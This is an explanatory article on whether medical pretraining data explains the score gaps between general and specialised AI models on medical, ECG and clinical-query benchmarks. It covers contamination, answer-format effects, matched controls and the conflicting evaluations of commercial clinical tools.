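# Does Domain-Specific Pretraining Explain the Gaps Between General and Specialised Models on Medical Benchmarks?

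## What is being compared, and what "explains the gap" means

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with known answers or marking criteria, that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The items may be exam questions, extracts from hospital notes, conversations with patients, medical images, or electrical recordings of the heart (electrocardiograms, ECGs) or brain (electroencephalograms, EEGs). General models are trained on many kinds of material. Specialised models have extra training on medical or signal data, and each usually starts from a general model, called its base model.

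Models' scores on these benchmarks can differ widely, and authors often attribute the difference to the better model having been trained on more medical text or more recordings. This may be right, but it is hard to check because many developers do not publish their training data, and because two models trained on different data usually also differ in size, training method and many other ways.

### How medical data gets into a model

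A language model begins as a network of random numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Models of the older BERT family instead learn to restore tokens that the program has hidden. Neither method requires labelled text, so the corpus can be enormous. After pretraining, a next-token model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions.

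Post-training makes a pretrained model usable. Developers fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good answers, then use reinforcement learning to adjust its weights so that it favours answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

Developers often make a specialised model through continued pretraining, in which they train a finished general model further on predicting tokens, using only medical text. Kerner (2024), in *Domain-Specific Pretraining of Language Models*, gives the usual reasoning that the general corpus provides a grasp of language that a small medical corpus could not, and that it is acceptable for the model to forget some of its general knowledge along the way. Where medical text is plentiful, developers can instead pretrain a model on it from scratch.

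Medical data can enter at each of these points. A web crawl contains medical pages even if the developer didn't seek them out. A developer may also add research abstracts to the pretraining mix, or put medical questions and answers into post-training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) lists the training data of several specialised models. Meditron was trained on clinical guidelines and journal articles, and Med42's sources included exam questions and medical flashcards. The paper also points out that the general models underneath may already have had the same text in their undisclosed corpora. The labels "general" and "medical" therefore describe the developers' intentions better than the contents of the corpora.

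Models for ECG and EEG go through similar stages with different data. A common method hides stretches of an unlabelled recording and trains the network to reconstruct them. Researchers then often freeze the network's weights and train a small classifier on its outputs, a setup in which the network is called a frozen encoder.

Post-training can change a model's score even when the pretraining data stays the same. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compares OpenAI's GPT-4 before and after post-training. On the four-option version of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the earlier version answered 86.1% correctly and the released version 81.4%.

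### What the benchmarks contain

The most familiar medical benchmarks use exam questions. The part of MedQA that researchers use most has 1,273 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). MedMCQA draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and researchers usually report scores on a subset of 4,183 questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a typical four-option question. A 22-year-old marathon runner has pain in his right ribs on long runs, and the fourth and fifth ribs do not move properly when he breathes out. The test-taker must choose the muscle that would help to correct this: anterior scalene, latissimus dorsi, pectoralis minor or quadratus lumborum. The answer is pectoralis minor, which is attached to those ribs. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on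 average.

PubMedQA works differently, although it looks similar in a results table. Each of its 500 test items pairs a research question with text from a published abstract, and the answer is yes, no or maybe. A hypothetical item might ask whether early physiotherapy shortens the hospital stay after a hip replacement, and include results from a trial that tested this. Because the evidence is provided, the item tests reading more than recall.

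Questions on clinical notes also test reading, but the text is much rougher. In MedNLI, the model gets a line from a real patient's notes and a statement written by a doctor, and has to decide whether the line implies the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In an invented example, the note reads "s/p carotid stenting, denies CP or SOB", the statement is that the patient has chest pain, and the right label is contradiction. The model has to understand abbreviations like CP (chest pain) and SOB (shortness of breath), and edited journal prose gives it little practice at this.

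OpenAI's HealthBench has no answer options. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it consists of 5,000 simulated conversations between an AI model and a patient or clinician, and a grader marks the model's replies against criteria that physicians wrote, 48,562 in total. In another invented example, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. One criterion might award points for asking the child's weight, and another might deduct points for naming an adult dose.

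In ECG and EEG classification the item is a recording and the answer is a category. A typical ECG item is ten seconds of signal from a patient, which the model must label as, say, normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation. A typical EEG item is thirty seconds from a sleeping person, to be assigned to one of five sleep stages. Because some categories are far commoner than others, researchers often report Cohen's kappa in place of plain accuracy:

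$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement between predictions and labels, and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A classifier that agrees with the labels 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%, has a kappa of 0.6. A gap of 0.1 in kappa is therefore not equivalent to a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy, and the two should not be averaged.

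### What a high score can reflect

Another item that Nori, King and colleagues reproduce describes a woman with too much calcium in her blood, and the candidate must say how parathyroid hormone raises calcium levels. A model might answer correctly because its training data included physiology textbooks. This is domain exposure, the presence of medical text, images or recordings in the training data. The model might also answer correctly because its training data included this question with its answer key, or a lightly reworded copy. This is benchmark exposure, usually known as contamination. A model with benchmark exposure can score well and still fail on a new patient with the same condition.

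The remaining possible explanation is familiarity with the answer format, which has nothing to do with medicine. To score on a multiple-choice test, a model has to pick from a lettered list and reply in a form that the scoring program accepts. Jeong and colleagues tested BioMedGPT-LM-7B, a specialised model, on eight sets of questions about clinical notes. It did significantly worse than its base model on all eight, often because it declined to answer or produced irrelevant text. They then restricted both models' output to the permitted answers. With the same weights, and so the same medical knowledge, the specialised model now did better than the base model on four sets, tied on one and did worse on three.

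Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect between unrelated models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, several of them medical. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points above older ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of roughly 100,000 questions, mostly from other multiple-choice tests, and the difference fell to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. They also took two benchmarks on which the newer models had shown no advantage and rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice, and the newer models then scored much higher than the older ones. Because the questions had not changed, practice at the format is a more natural explanation than memorisation. The MMLU result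 pools all subjects, so it does not show how large the effect is for the medical ones alone.

The categories also overlap. Med42's extra training included questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Even if all of them came from the benchmarks' training sets, such questions teach medicine, those exam writers' habits and the answer format together, so a later rise in the score does not show which of these caused it.

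### The effect of domain data, and the share of a gap

Suppose one could train the same model twice. Both copies have the same architecture, the same training procedure and the same common corpus $C$. One copy also gets the domain data $D$, and the other gets an equal amount of other data $R$ in its place. If $S$ is the benchmark score, the effect of the domain data is

$$E = S(C + D) - S(C + R), \qquad |D| = |R|$$

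The copy trained on $C + R$ is the matched control. The equal amounts matter, because more training of almost any kind can improve a model, and a control that simply had less training would credit the medical text with that improvement. (An untrained copy of the network, the random-initialisation control, is a useful check for a different purpose: it measures what pretraining as a whole adds.)

Now take two different models, X and Y, with X ahead on some benchmark. The share of the gap that domain data explains is the effect divided by the observed difference:

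$$\text{share explained} = \frac{E}{S_X - S_Y}$$

Suppose model X scores 85% on an exam benchmark and model Y scores 65%, a gap of 20 points. X's developer trained it on a large medical corpus that Y never had. The developer then trains a second copy of X, replacing that corpus with the same amount of ordinary web text, and the copy scores 81%. The effect of the medical corpus is 4 points, and its share of the gap is 4/20, or 20%. The other 16 points come from other differences. X may be larger, or may have had more training overall, better post-training, or a prompt that suited it.

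The medical corpus may not account for all 20 points of the gap between these two models, even though only X was trained on it.

The domain data $D$ has to be data that X had and Y lacked. If both had the same medical corpus, removing it from X might still cut X's score by 4 points, but that would not explain why X beats Y. The share of the gap explained can also exceed 100%. If Y had scored 83% in the example, the gap would be 2 points and the share 200%, meaning that X would have scored below Y without its medical data. $E$ is specific to each model, so an effect measured on one model may not hold for another.

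Researchers rarely run exactly this experiment, but some studies allow a partial calculation. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) made BioBERT by training BERT, Google's general language model, further on biomedical articles. On biomedical question answering, BioBERT beat the best earlier systems by 12.24 points of mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near the top of a model's list of answers the right one is. BERT without biomedical pretraining beat those systems by 7.0 points. The remaining 5.2 points, or 43% of the gap, come from everything that differs between the two models, including the biomedical text and nearly 23 days of extra training. Lee and colleagues had no copy of BERT trained for 23 more days on general text, so nobody can separate the effect of the biomedical text from that of the extra training.

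Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, came closer to a matched control. T5-Base is a general model with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), pretrained on about 34 billion tokens. They trained the same architecture from scratch on 40 billion tokens of hospital notes. After fine-tuning on MedNLI, the general version scored 81.8% and the clinical version 85.5%, a difference of 3.7 points. The match was imperfect. The clinical model's vocabulary was built from clinical text, which probably helped it, but its 40 billion tokens were 2 billion repeated many times, which probably did not. When they repeated the comparison at 770 million parameters, the difference shrank to 2.3 points, and it also shrank on all four of their other measures. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that the effect of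 clinical text is not fixed.

### From standard practice to open question

In 2020 Gu, Tinn and colleagues went further than BioBERT in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. They introduced PubMedBERT, which they pretrained from scratch on biomedical abstracts. They argued that continued pretraining leaves a model with a general vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary splits "naloxone", the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four meaningless pieces, while PubMedBERT's includes the whole word. They reported substantial gains over continued pretraining, and specialised pretraining became the normal way to build a medical language model. In July 2023 a review by Yang, Tan and colleagues, *Large language models in health care*, still described domain-specific models as surpassing general ones.

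In March 2023, Nori, King and colleagues reported that GPT-4, which had no medical specialisation that they knew of, scored 81.4% on MedQA. Med-PaLM, a Google model that clinicians had helped adapt to medicine, had scored 67.2%. In November, Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score by about 9 points, to above 90%, by changing only the prompting method. They agreed that specialised pretraining had clearly helped the early, small models, but doubted that it still helped much larger ones.

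Lehman and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion that February. On MedNLI, a model with 345 million parameters and pretraining on biomedical and clinical text scored 90.0%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 80.5%. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one came from exam questions and the other from hospital notes. Even specialised models can rank differently on the two. GatorTron, pretrained largely on hospital notes, beat PubMedGPT, pretrained on journal articles, on MedNLI but was 10 points worse on USMLE questions. The small models had also been fine-tuned on the task, whereas GPT-3 was only prompted. Neither GPT-4's win over Med-PaLM nor GPT-3's loss on MedNLI measures $E$. GPT-4's corpus is undisclosed and may have included a lot of medical text, so its win shows that a developer can do without a separate medical training stage, but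 not that it can do without medical data.

Evidence on $E$ itself has to come from other sources: developers' disclosures, the contents of open corpora, probes of finished models, comparisons of medical models with their base models, experiments that add, remove or replace training data, and methods that trace a model's answers to documents or to parts of its network.

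## Inferring training exposure from a score gap between unrelated models

In *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark*, Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested how well 19 AI models can justify a diagnosis from an ECG step by step. Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model from Alibaba, completed about four times as many cases as Meta's larger general model, Llama-3.2-Vision 11B. Oh and colleagues took this to suggest that Qwen's training corpus included medical or ECG data and that Llama had probably seen little of either. They cite no evidence about the contents of either corpus, so the inference rests on the scores. But it can be checked against the results they published for the other 17 models and for several control experiments.

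### How the benchmark works

The benchmark's ECGs record the heart from twelve angles, called leads. Each heartbeat normally appears as a small P wave, a sharp QRS complex and a rounded T wave, and many diagnoses depend on how wide, tall or far apart these are.

Each of the benchmark's more than 6,400 cases pairs a ten-second recording with one of 17 diagnoses, which the recording may or may not show. The recordings come from two public collections, PTB-XL (3,084 cases) and MIMIC-IV-ECG (3,359). To make the answer key, a program measured the waves in each recording and turned the measurements into findings. For example, it counted the PR interval (the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex) as prolonged if it exceeded 200 milliseconds in most beats. The program then combined the findings into a diagnosis, using rules that three specialists had validated. Oh and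 colleagues kept only cases where this diagnosis matched the collection's own label and removed borderline ones, so the remaining cases are textbook examples.

Nearly all the models received the recording as a picture. Each test starts with a direct question, such as whether the ECG shows complete left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that delays the left side of the heart. Whatever the model replies, it then has to go through four steps:

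1. **Criterion selection.** The model picks from a list the criterion that it should check, such as the width of the QRS complex.
2. **Finding identification.** It says whether the finding is present in this recording.
3. **Grounding.** It points to the evidence by choosing the leads that show the finding, the stretch of time where it appears, or the range that the measured value falls into. Some findings need only one or two of these.
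4. **Diagnostic decision.** It answers yes or no to the diagnosis, or replies that further findings are required.

The four steps repeat for every finding the diagnosis depends on. Left bundle branch block can involve four findings, and the average case has about 11 questions.

Oh and colleagues report four main measures. Initial diagnosis accuracy is the share of correct answers to the opening question. Completion is the share of cases in which the model gets every step right. Depth is the average number of steps, from 0 to 4, that the model passes for each finding. For the last measure, which I will call guided accuracy, the prompt supplies the correct answers to all the earlier steps, and the model makes only the final decision.

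These are some of the results on PTB-XL:

| Model | Type | Initial diagnosis (%) | Completion (%) | Depth (0–4) | Guided accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | – | 49.65 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 33.70 |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 51.43 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 32.85 |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 55.22 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 78.21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | general | 46.69 | 1.36 | 1.02 | 78.79 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 90B | general | 56.23 | 3.60 | 1.36 | 91.02 |
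| Qwen3-VL 8B | general | 53.70 | 5.80 | 1.52 | 87.48 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | general | 59.40 | 5.90 | 1.62 | 89.53 |
| PULSE 7B | ECG | 81.36 | 3.89 | 1.24 | 34.50 |
| GEM 7B | ECG | 84.40 | 4.35 | 1.34 | 67.28 |
| ECG-R1-RL 8B | ECG | 85.86 | 6.42 | 1.79 | 22.60 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general | 63.72 | 6.84 | 2.08 | 91.96 |

### Chance, and the role of the recording

Qwen completed 179 cases (5.80%) and Llama completed 42 (1.36%). Random answers would complete about seven. If the cases are roughly independent, the 4.4-point difference has a standard error of about half a point, so it is much too large to be sampling error. A similar gap appears on MIMIC-IV-ECG, where Qwen completed 5.39% and Llama 1.34%.

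A fourfold difference in completion rate can come from a modest difference in skill, though. Suppose a case has ten steps and success at one step doesn't affect the next. A model that gets 75% of steps right completes $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of its cases. A model that gets 65% right completes 1.3%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but in this example a ten-point difference in accuracy per step is enough to produce a gap of this size.

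Random answering is also a low bar. A model that has read about cardiology can pass the criterion steps without looking at the ECG, and then has to guess only the rest. Oh and colleagues tested how far models depend on the recording by withholding it, or by swapping in an unrelated one from a case with a different diagnosis. They did this for three models on PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. The completion rates on PTB-XL were as follows:

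| Model | Correct ECG (%) | Wrong ECG (%) | No ECG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 4.35 | 1.82 | 2.17 |
| ECG-R1-RL | 6.42 | 3.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.84 | 5.35 | 2.50 |

Completion depends on the recording, but only weakly for Gemini-3-Flash. It completed 5.35% of cases when given the wrong patient's ECG, nearly as many as Qwen completed with the right one. A score of 5.80% is therefore compatible with very little ECG reading. Oh and colleagues did not run these controls on Qwen or Llama, so it is unknown how much, if any, of the gap between those two models depends on the ECG signal.

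A general practitioner and a specialist in internal medicine took the same test on 73 of the PTB-XL cases and completed 56% and 71% of them. GEM, ECG-R1-RL and Gemini-3-Flash completed between 3% and 8% of the same cases. So the questions can be answered from the pictures, and the difference between Qwen and Llama is at the bottom of the scale.

Qwen's answers to the opening question give little sign that it can recognise these conditions. It scored 53.70% on PTB-XL, where 1,707 of the 3,084 cases are negative, so a model that always answered "no" would score 55.35%. Llama's 46.69% on PTB-XL is what one would expect from a model that guesses "yes" too often. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, Qwen did slightly better than a constant "no", scoring 53.50% against 50.73%. Without an ECG, GEM matched the score for a constant "no" on both datasets, so it probably answered "no" every time.

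### Models with known medical or ECG training

If medical data explained Qwen's lead, we would expect models with documented medical training to do well too. MedGemma is Google's medical version of its general model Gemma 3. The 4B version completed 0.58% of the PTB-XL cases, fewer than half as many as Llama 11B, and even the 27B version did slightly worse than Llama. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma outperformed much larger general models on medical vision tasks, so these results don't reflect a general weakness with medical images.

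MedGemma's result is a limited counterexample. Medical training need not include many ECGs, so the result is more relevant to the suggestion that Qwen saw medical data than to the suggestion that it saw ECGs. Oh and colleagues also found that the smallest models, including MedGemma 4B, often gave irrelevant or repetitive replies, which lowers a score regardless of what the model learned in training. Another medical model, Hulu-Med 7B, completed 4.54%. The range among models with medical training is almost as wide as the gap between Qwen and Llama, so medical training alone does not predict a high completion rate.

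The ECG models are a closer test, and their results are stranger. PULSE and GEM, both fine-tuned to interpret ECGs, completed fewer cases than Qwen 8B. ECG-R1-RL, whose developers tuned it on data from PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG, had a completion rate only 0.6 points higher than Qwen's. Yet all three were far ahead on the opening question, scoring between 81% and 86%. Without a recording, GEM and ECG-R1-RL fell to between 50% and 55% on that question.

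Known exposure to ECGs therefore does have a visible effect on this benchmark, but in initial diagnosis rather than completion. Oh and colleagues attribute ECG-R1-RL's high initial accuracy to its training on the source datasets, and some of that accuracy could come from benchmark exposure. Qwen's results on PTB-XL show no such effect.

Fine-tuning and pretraining may affect a model differently. Fine-tuning may have taught ECG-R1-RL to diagnose ECGs while damaging its ability to handle an unfamiliar conversation. Two results are good evidence of this. When given all the correct findings, the model reached the right decision only 22.60% of the time, worse than answering at random, because it kept replying that it needed further findings. In a separate experiment that allowed only yes or no answers, it got about 90% right. Its completion rate therefore understates what it learned about ECGs.

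ECG-R1-RL has trouble locating findings as well as with the answer format. On the physicians' PTB-XL cases, it chose the correct stretch of the recording 25.7% of the time, about what guessing among four options would give, while Gemini-3-Flash did so 53.3% of the time. ECG-R1-RL was better than Gemini at saying whether a finding was present, by 73.1% to 61.0%. ECG training seems to have helped it recognise abnormalities more than locate them, and a case counts as complete only if the model does both. A low completion rate is therefore poor evidence that a model was not trained on ECGs, and Qwen's somewhat higher rate is poor evidence that Qwen was.

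### Other explanations for the gap

Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision come from different companies and differ in almost every part of their design and training. The table lists the main explanations for their score gap other than domain exposure, what is known about each, and an observation that would help distinguish it from exposure.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would separate it from exposure |
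|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama's completion rises from 1.36% at 11B to 3.60% at 90B. Qwen's barely changes between 8B and 32B. | Test models of several sizes with the same training corpus. Any difference between them cannot come from what the corpus contains. |
| Model generation | Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen3-VL in 2025. | Test several general models from each year. If the newer ones lead by as much on non-medical picture questions, the lead needs no medical explanation. |
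| Vision encoder (the part of the network that converts a picture into input for the language model) | Qwen3-VL 32B scored 87.0% on a test of simple shapes and lines in its developers' own comparison. | Have both models locate peaks and measure widths in line graphs that are not ECGs. |
| Instruction following | Qwen leads Llama by 8.7 points in guided accuracy, where the prompt supplies the findings. | Run an equally long chain of questions about a non-medical subject. |
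| Answer format | Forgiving wrong decisions where the right reply was "further findings are required" leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 6.23% to 1.75%. | Fine-tune both models on the same non-medical questions in this format, then repeat the test. |
| Prompt | All the models received the same system prompt. | Repeat the test with several prompts and compare each model's best result. |
| Chance and guessing habits | Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. Nobody has measured how well Qwen and Llama guess. | Withhold or swap the ECG for these two models, and change the order of the options. |

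The figure for shapes and lines comes from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and is for VlmsAreBlind, a test with tasks such as counting line crossings. Qwen3-VL 32B had the highest score in that comparison, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A general skill at following lines could plausibly help a model read an ECG even if it had no exposure to medicine, although the 8B version may be worse at following lines.

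Moving to the larger Llama closes half of the gap between Llama 11B and Qwen 8B, and nothing suggests that Meta gave the larger model more ECGs. Size cannot directly explain why an 8B model beats an 11B one, but differences of this order evidently arise between models for reasons other than medical data.

Guided accuracy gives the best clue to what those reasons might be. The model doesn't need to look at the ECG in this part of the test, and Gemini-3-Flash scored slightly higher on PTB-XL without it. Qwen's lead here suggests that it is better at keeping track of a long conversation and drawing the conclusion the prompt calls for, which would also help with completion. However, more cardiology text in Qwen's corpus could have the same effect.

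Oh and colleagues tested MedGemma but not Gemma 3, its base model. They could have learned more about the effect of medical training by comparing the two, because the models share an architecture and general pretraining. The comparison would have required no information about any model's training corpus.

### Newer models on ECGs

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian et al., 2026) tested seven newer general models on ECG images from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model had to identify the heart rhythm and the main abnormalities. Its score combined an overall quality rating with the share of the cardiologists' key points that it mentioned.

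ECG reading was the models' weakest of the benchmark's 13 tasks, with an average score of 17.25 out of 100 and a best score of 20.15. On interpreting other heart images, mostly CT scans of the coronary arteries, the models scored between 35 and 52. The top two models on ECG reading were only 0.06 points apart. With scores this close, we can infer almost nothing about what each model was trained on from their order on this task.

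Even the low average needs some caution. The seven models also averaged 17.34% on a set of five-option ethics questions, where guessing would give 20%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty answer key could be one cause, even though two senior cardiologists reviewed the items and reference answers for every task. They raise no such doubt about the ECG task. The newest models in the study date from May 2026, so the scores do not show what later models can do. The scores also cannot be compared with the completion rates above, because the task and the scoring are different.

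### Commercial medical tools against general models

In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that seemed to show the reverse of the usual pattern. Three general models outperformed two commercial tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on all three tests.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes three tests. One used 500 questions from MedQA, another used 500 items from HealthBench, and the third used 100 real queries that physicians had typed into an AI model at work. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German site heise online, adds that twelve physicians rated the answers to these queries from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The third test also included Google's AI Overview, the summary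 that appears above search results.

| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (0–100) | Real queries (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500, which is well within sampling error. The scores of the three general models span 7.2 points. On HealthBench, the gap between OpenEvidence and the lowest-scoring general model is much larger, at 14.4 points.

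The models may have seen both of these tests in training. According to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the journal's reviewers objected that general models' training data included the answers, so the researchers added the 100 real queries. The models are unlikely to have seen those queries in training because they came from inside a hospital system, and the general models still led. Memorised answers therefore cannot explain the whole result.

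OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing this contamination and an alleged conflict of interest. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard. Eric Oermann, who co-wrote the study, told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests.

Even if one accepts all the scores, they do not isolate the effect of medical training. The commercial tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate combine a base model, which may have been trained further on medical text, with other components. These typically include retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. The companies have not published which base models they use or how they train them.

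Let $B$ be a tool's base model, $M$ the same model after any medical training, $T$ the finished tool, and $G$ the general model that it competes with. The difference in score between the tool and its competitor is the sum of three parts:

$$S_T - S_G = (S_B - S_G) + (S_M - S_B) + (S_T - S_M)$$

Only the left-hand side is known. On MedQA, OpenEvidence scored 7.8 points below Gemini. To take two invented examples, its base model could be 12 points worse than Gemini, with medical training adding 3 points and retrieval and the other components adding 1.2. Or the base model could be just as good as Gemini, with medical training subtracting 5 points and the other components subtracting 2.8. Both add up to −7.8, so the study does not show whether medical training helped or hurt. Even $S_M - S_B$ would mix the effect of medical text with that of extra training, as with BioBERT.

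A product's rating can depend heavily on components other than its model. Dennstädt reports that UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the real queries, while the general models declined 1% to 3%. A company may prefer its product to decline when it lacks a good source, and that choice can lower the rating without any change in what the underlying model knows.

Dennstädt also reports that the researchers suspected that general models benefit from more extensive training data and faster development. They again inferred a difference in training data from a difference in scores, this time in favour of the general models. They added that the tools' proprietary designs prevented a definitive explanation.

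### The opposite result

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found OpenEvidence ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

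Each system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria, most of all on the quality of its sources.

The study has weaknesses that favour OpenEvidence. The questions came from its own users, who may send it the kind of question it handles well. The company also ran the survey, although unaffiliated researchers agreed the plan and analysed the results. It emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

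HealthBench allows a more direct comparison between the two studies. Feng and colleagues repeated their test on 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence again led on accuracy, with a win difference of +14.1. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it had trailed every general model on HealthBench by more than 14 points. Both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer comparison models do not explain the reversal.

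Grading methods may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Spichak reports that Vishwanath and colleagues had a panel of three AI models assess the benchmark answers, whereas Feng and colleagues used physicians. AI graders do have biases, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers when Feng and colleagues used it as a judge. But the AI judges in that study mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so using AI graders would not by itself reverse the ranking. The studies also used different questions and differed in whether graders scored answers singly or in pairs, and OpenEvidence may have changed between them.

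A preference for fuller answers might also account for part of GPT-5.5's poor result. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system had a positive win difference on accuracy when its answer was longer.

The *Nature Medicine* study and the study by Feng and colleagues tested the same product, but using their score gaps to judge the value of specialised medical training data would lead to conflicting conclusions. The first would suggest that such data is of little use, and the second that it is very useful. Feng and colleagues attribute the product's lead in their study to engineering and customisation for clinicians, and do not claim that it reflects a medical corpus.

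Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a third ranking in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. They tested ten systems on 1,536 Chinese-language items, and the two medical systems came first and second overall. Baichuan-M4 scored 0.563 on a scale from 0 to 1, and OpenEvidence scored 0.449, just ahead of the general model Kimi-K3 at 0.446.

The results for separate parts of this benchmark suggest that the systems differed little in factual knowledge. On 319 questions about what clinical guidelines recommend, every system got between 311 and 318 right. They differed much more in applying the guidelines to a patient. OpenEvidence came seventh on cases that stated the clinical question and first on cases that presented only a laboratory report and some context, while Baichuan-M4 came first and second respectively. A large medical corpus might help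 a system both recall and apply guidelines, but it would not obviously produce such different rankings on the two kinds of case.

Part of the score also depends on product features. An answer earned points for matching evidence only if it named a supporting source, which is easier for a system that searches the literature. Longer answers also scored higher in a test of two general models. Zhao and colleagues draw no conclusion about medical systems as a class, because they tested only two such systems and used OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from the rest.

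### A comparison that includes the base model

In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) gave seven general and three medical models 63 open-ended questions about HIV, ranging from basic facts to complicated patient histories. GPT-4o, which was not among the models tested, graded the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers explicitly decline to draw a causal conclusion from their rankings.

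| Model | Type | Comprehension | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general | 4.08 | 3.98 | 4.43 |
| MedGemma 27B | medical | 3.96 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 3.89 | 3.68 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | general | 3.63 | 3.51 | 3.94 |
| Meditron 3 70B | medical | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.90 |
| Med42 v2 70B | medical | 3.61 | 3.45 | 3.90 |

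Two of the three medical models did worse than Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues reject this as evidence that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differ in architecture, age, amount of training and general ability. Med42 also lost points because it sometimes returned no answer, which scored zero.

The researchers recommend comparing models from the same family instead. In their own results, MedGemma 27B beat its base model, Gemma 3 27B, by 0.33 points on comprehension, 0.36 on reasoning and 0.44 on knowledge. The same scores therefore make medical training look helpful when one compares a medical model with its base, but unhelpful when one compares unrelated models. The MedGemma comparison doesn't show which part of the additional training helped. Some of the questions came from United States licensing exams, and the researchers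 note that models' training data may have included such material.

Their retrieval experiment also bears on the commercial tools. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma 27B extracts from HIV treatment guidelines with each question, and both models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge fell slightly. For many questions, the extracts did not contain the answer. With those questions removed, retrieval helped Llama on the harder questions but hurt it on the basic ones, and it helped MedGemma in only one of the three categories. We therefore cannot assume that retrieval raises a tool's score, or isolate the effect of medical training by subtracting a standard amount for retrieval.

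Elsewhere in the article, Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues are less cautious, and suggest that the models' strong factual recall probably comes from exposure to large medical corpora, such as textbooks and guidelines. This is more plausible than the corresponding claim about Qwen, since a model could hardly recall facts about HIV treatment that were not in its training data. Such exposure would explain how models can answer medical questions at all, but nearly all large general models have probably been trained on a lot of medical text, so it does not explain why Gemini scored higher than Llama.

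## What developers disclose and what open corpora contain

Inspecting a model's training corpus is the direct way to learn whether it included medical data, but outsiders can rarely do that. The developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, release neither the weights nor the data. Anyone can download the weights of Llama, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, but not their full training corpora. Only a few projects, such as OLMo in the United States and Apertus in Switzerland, publish their training data as well.

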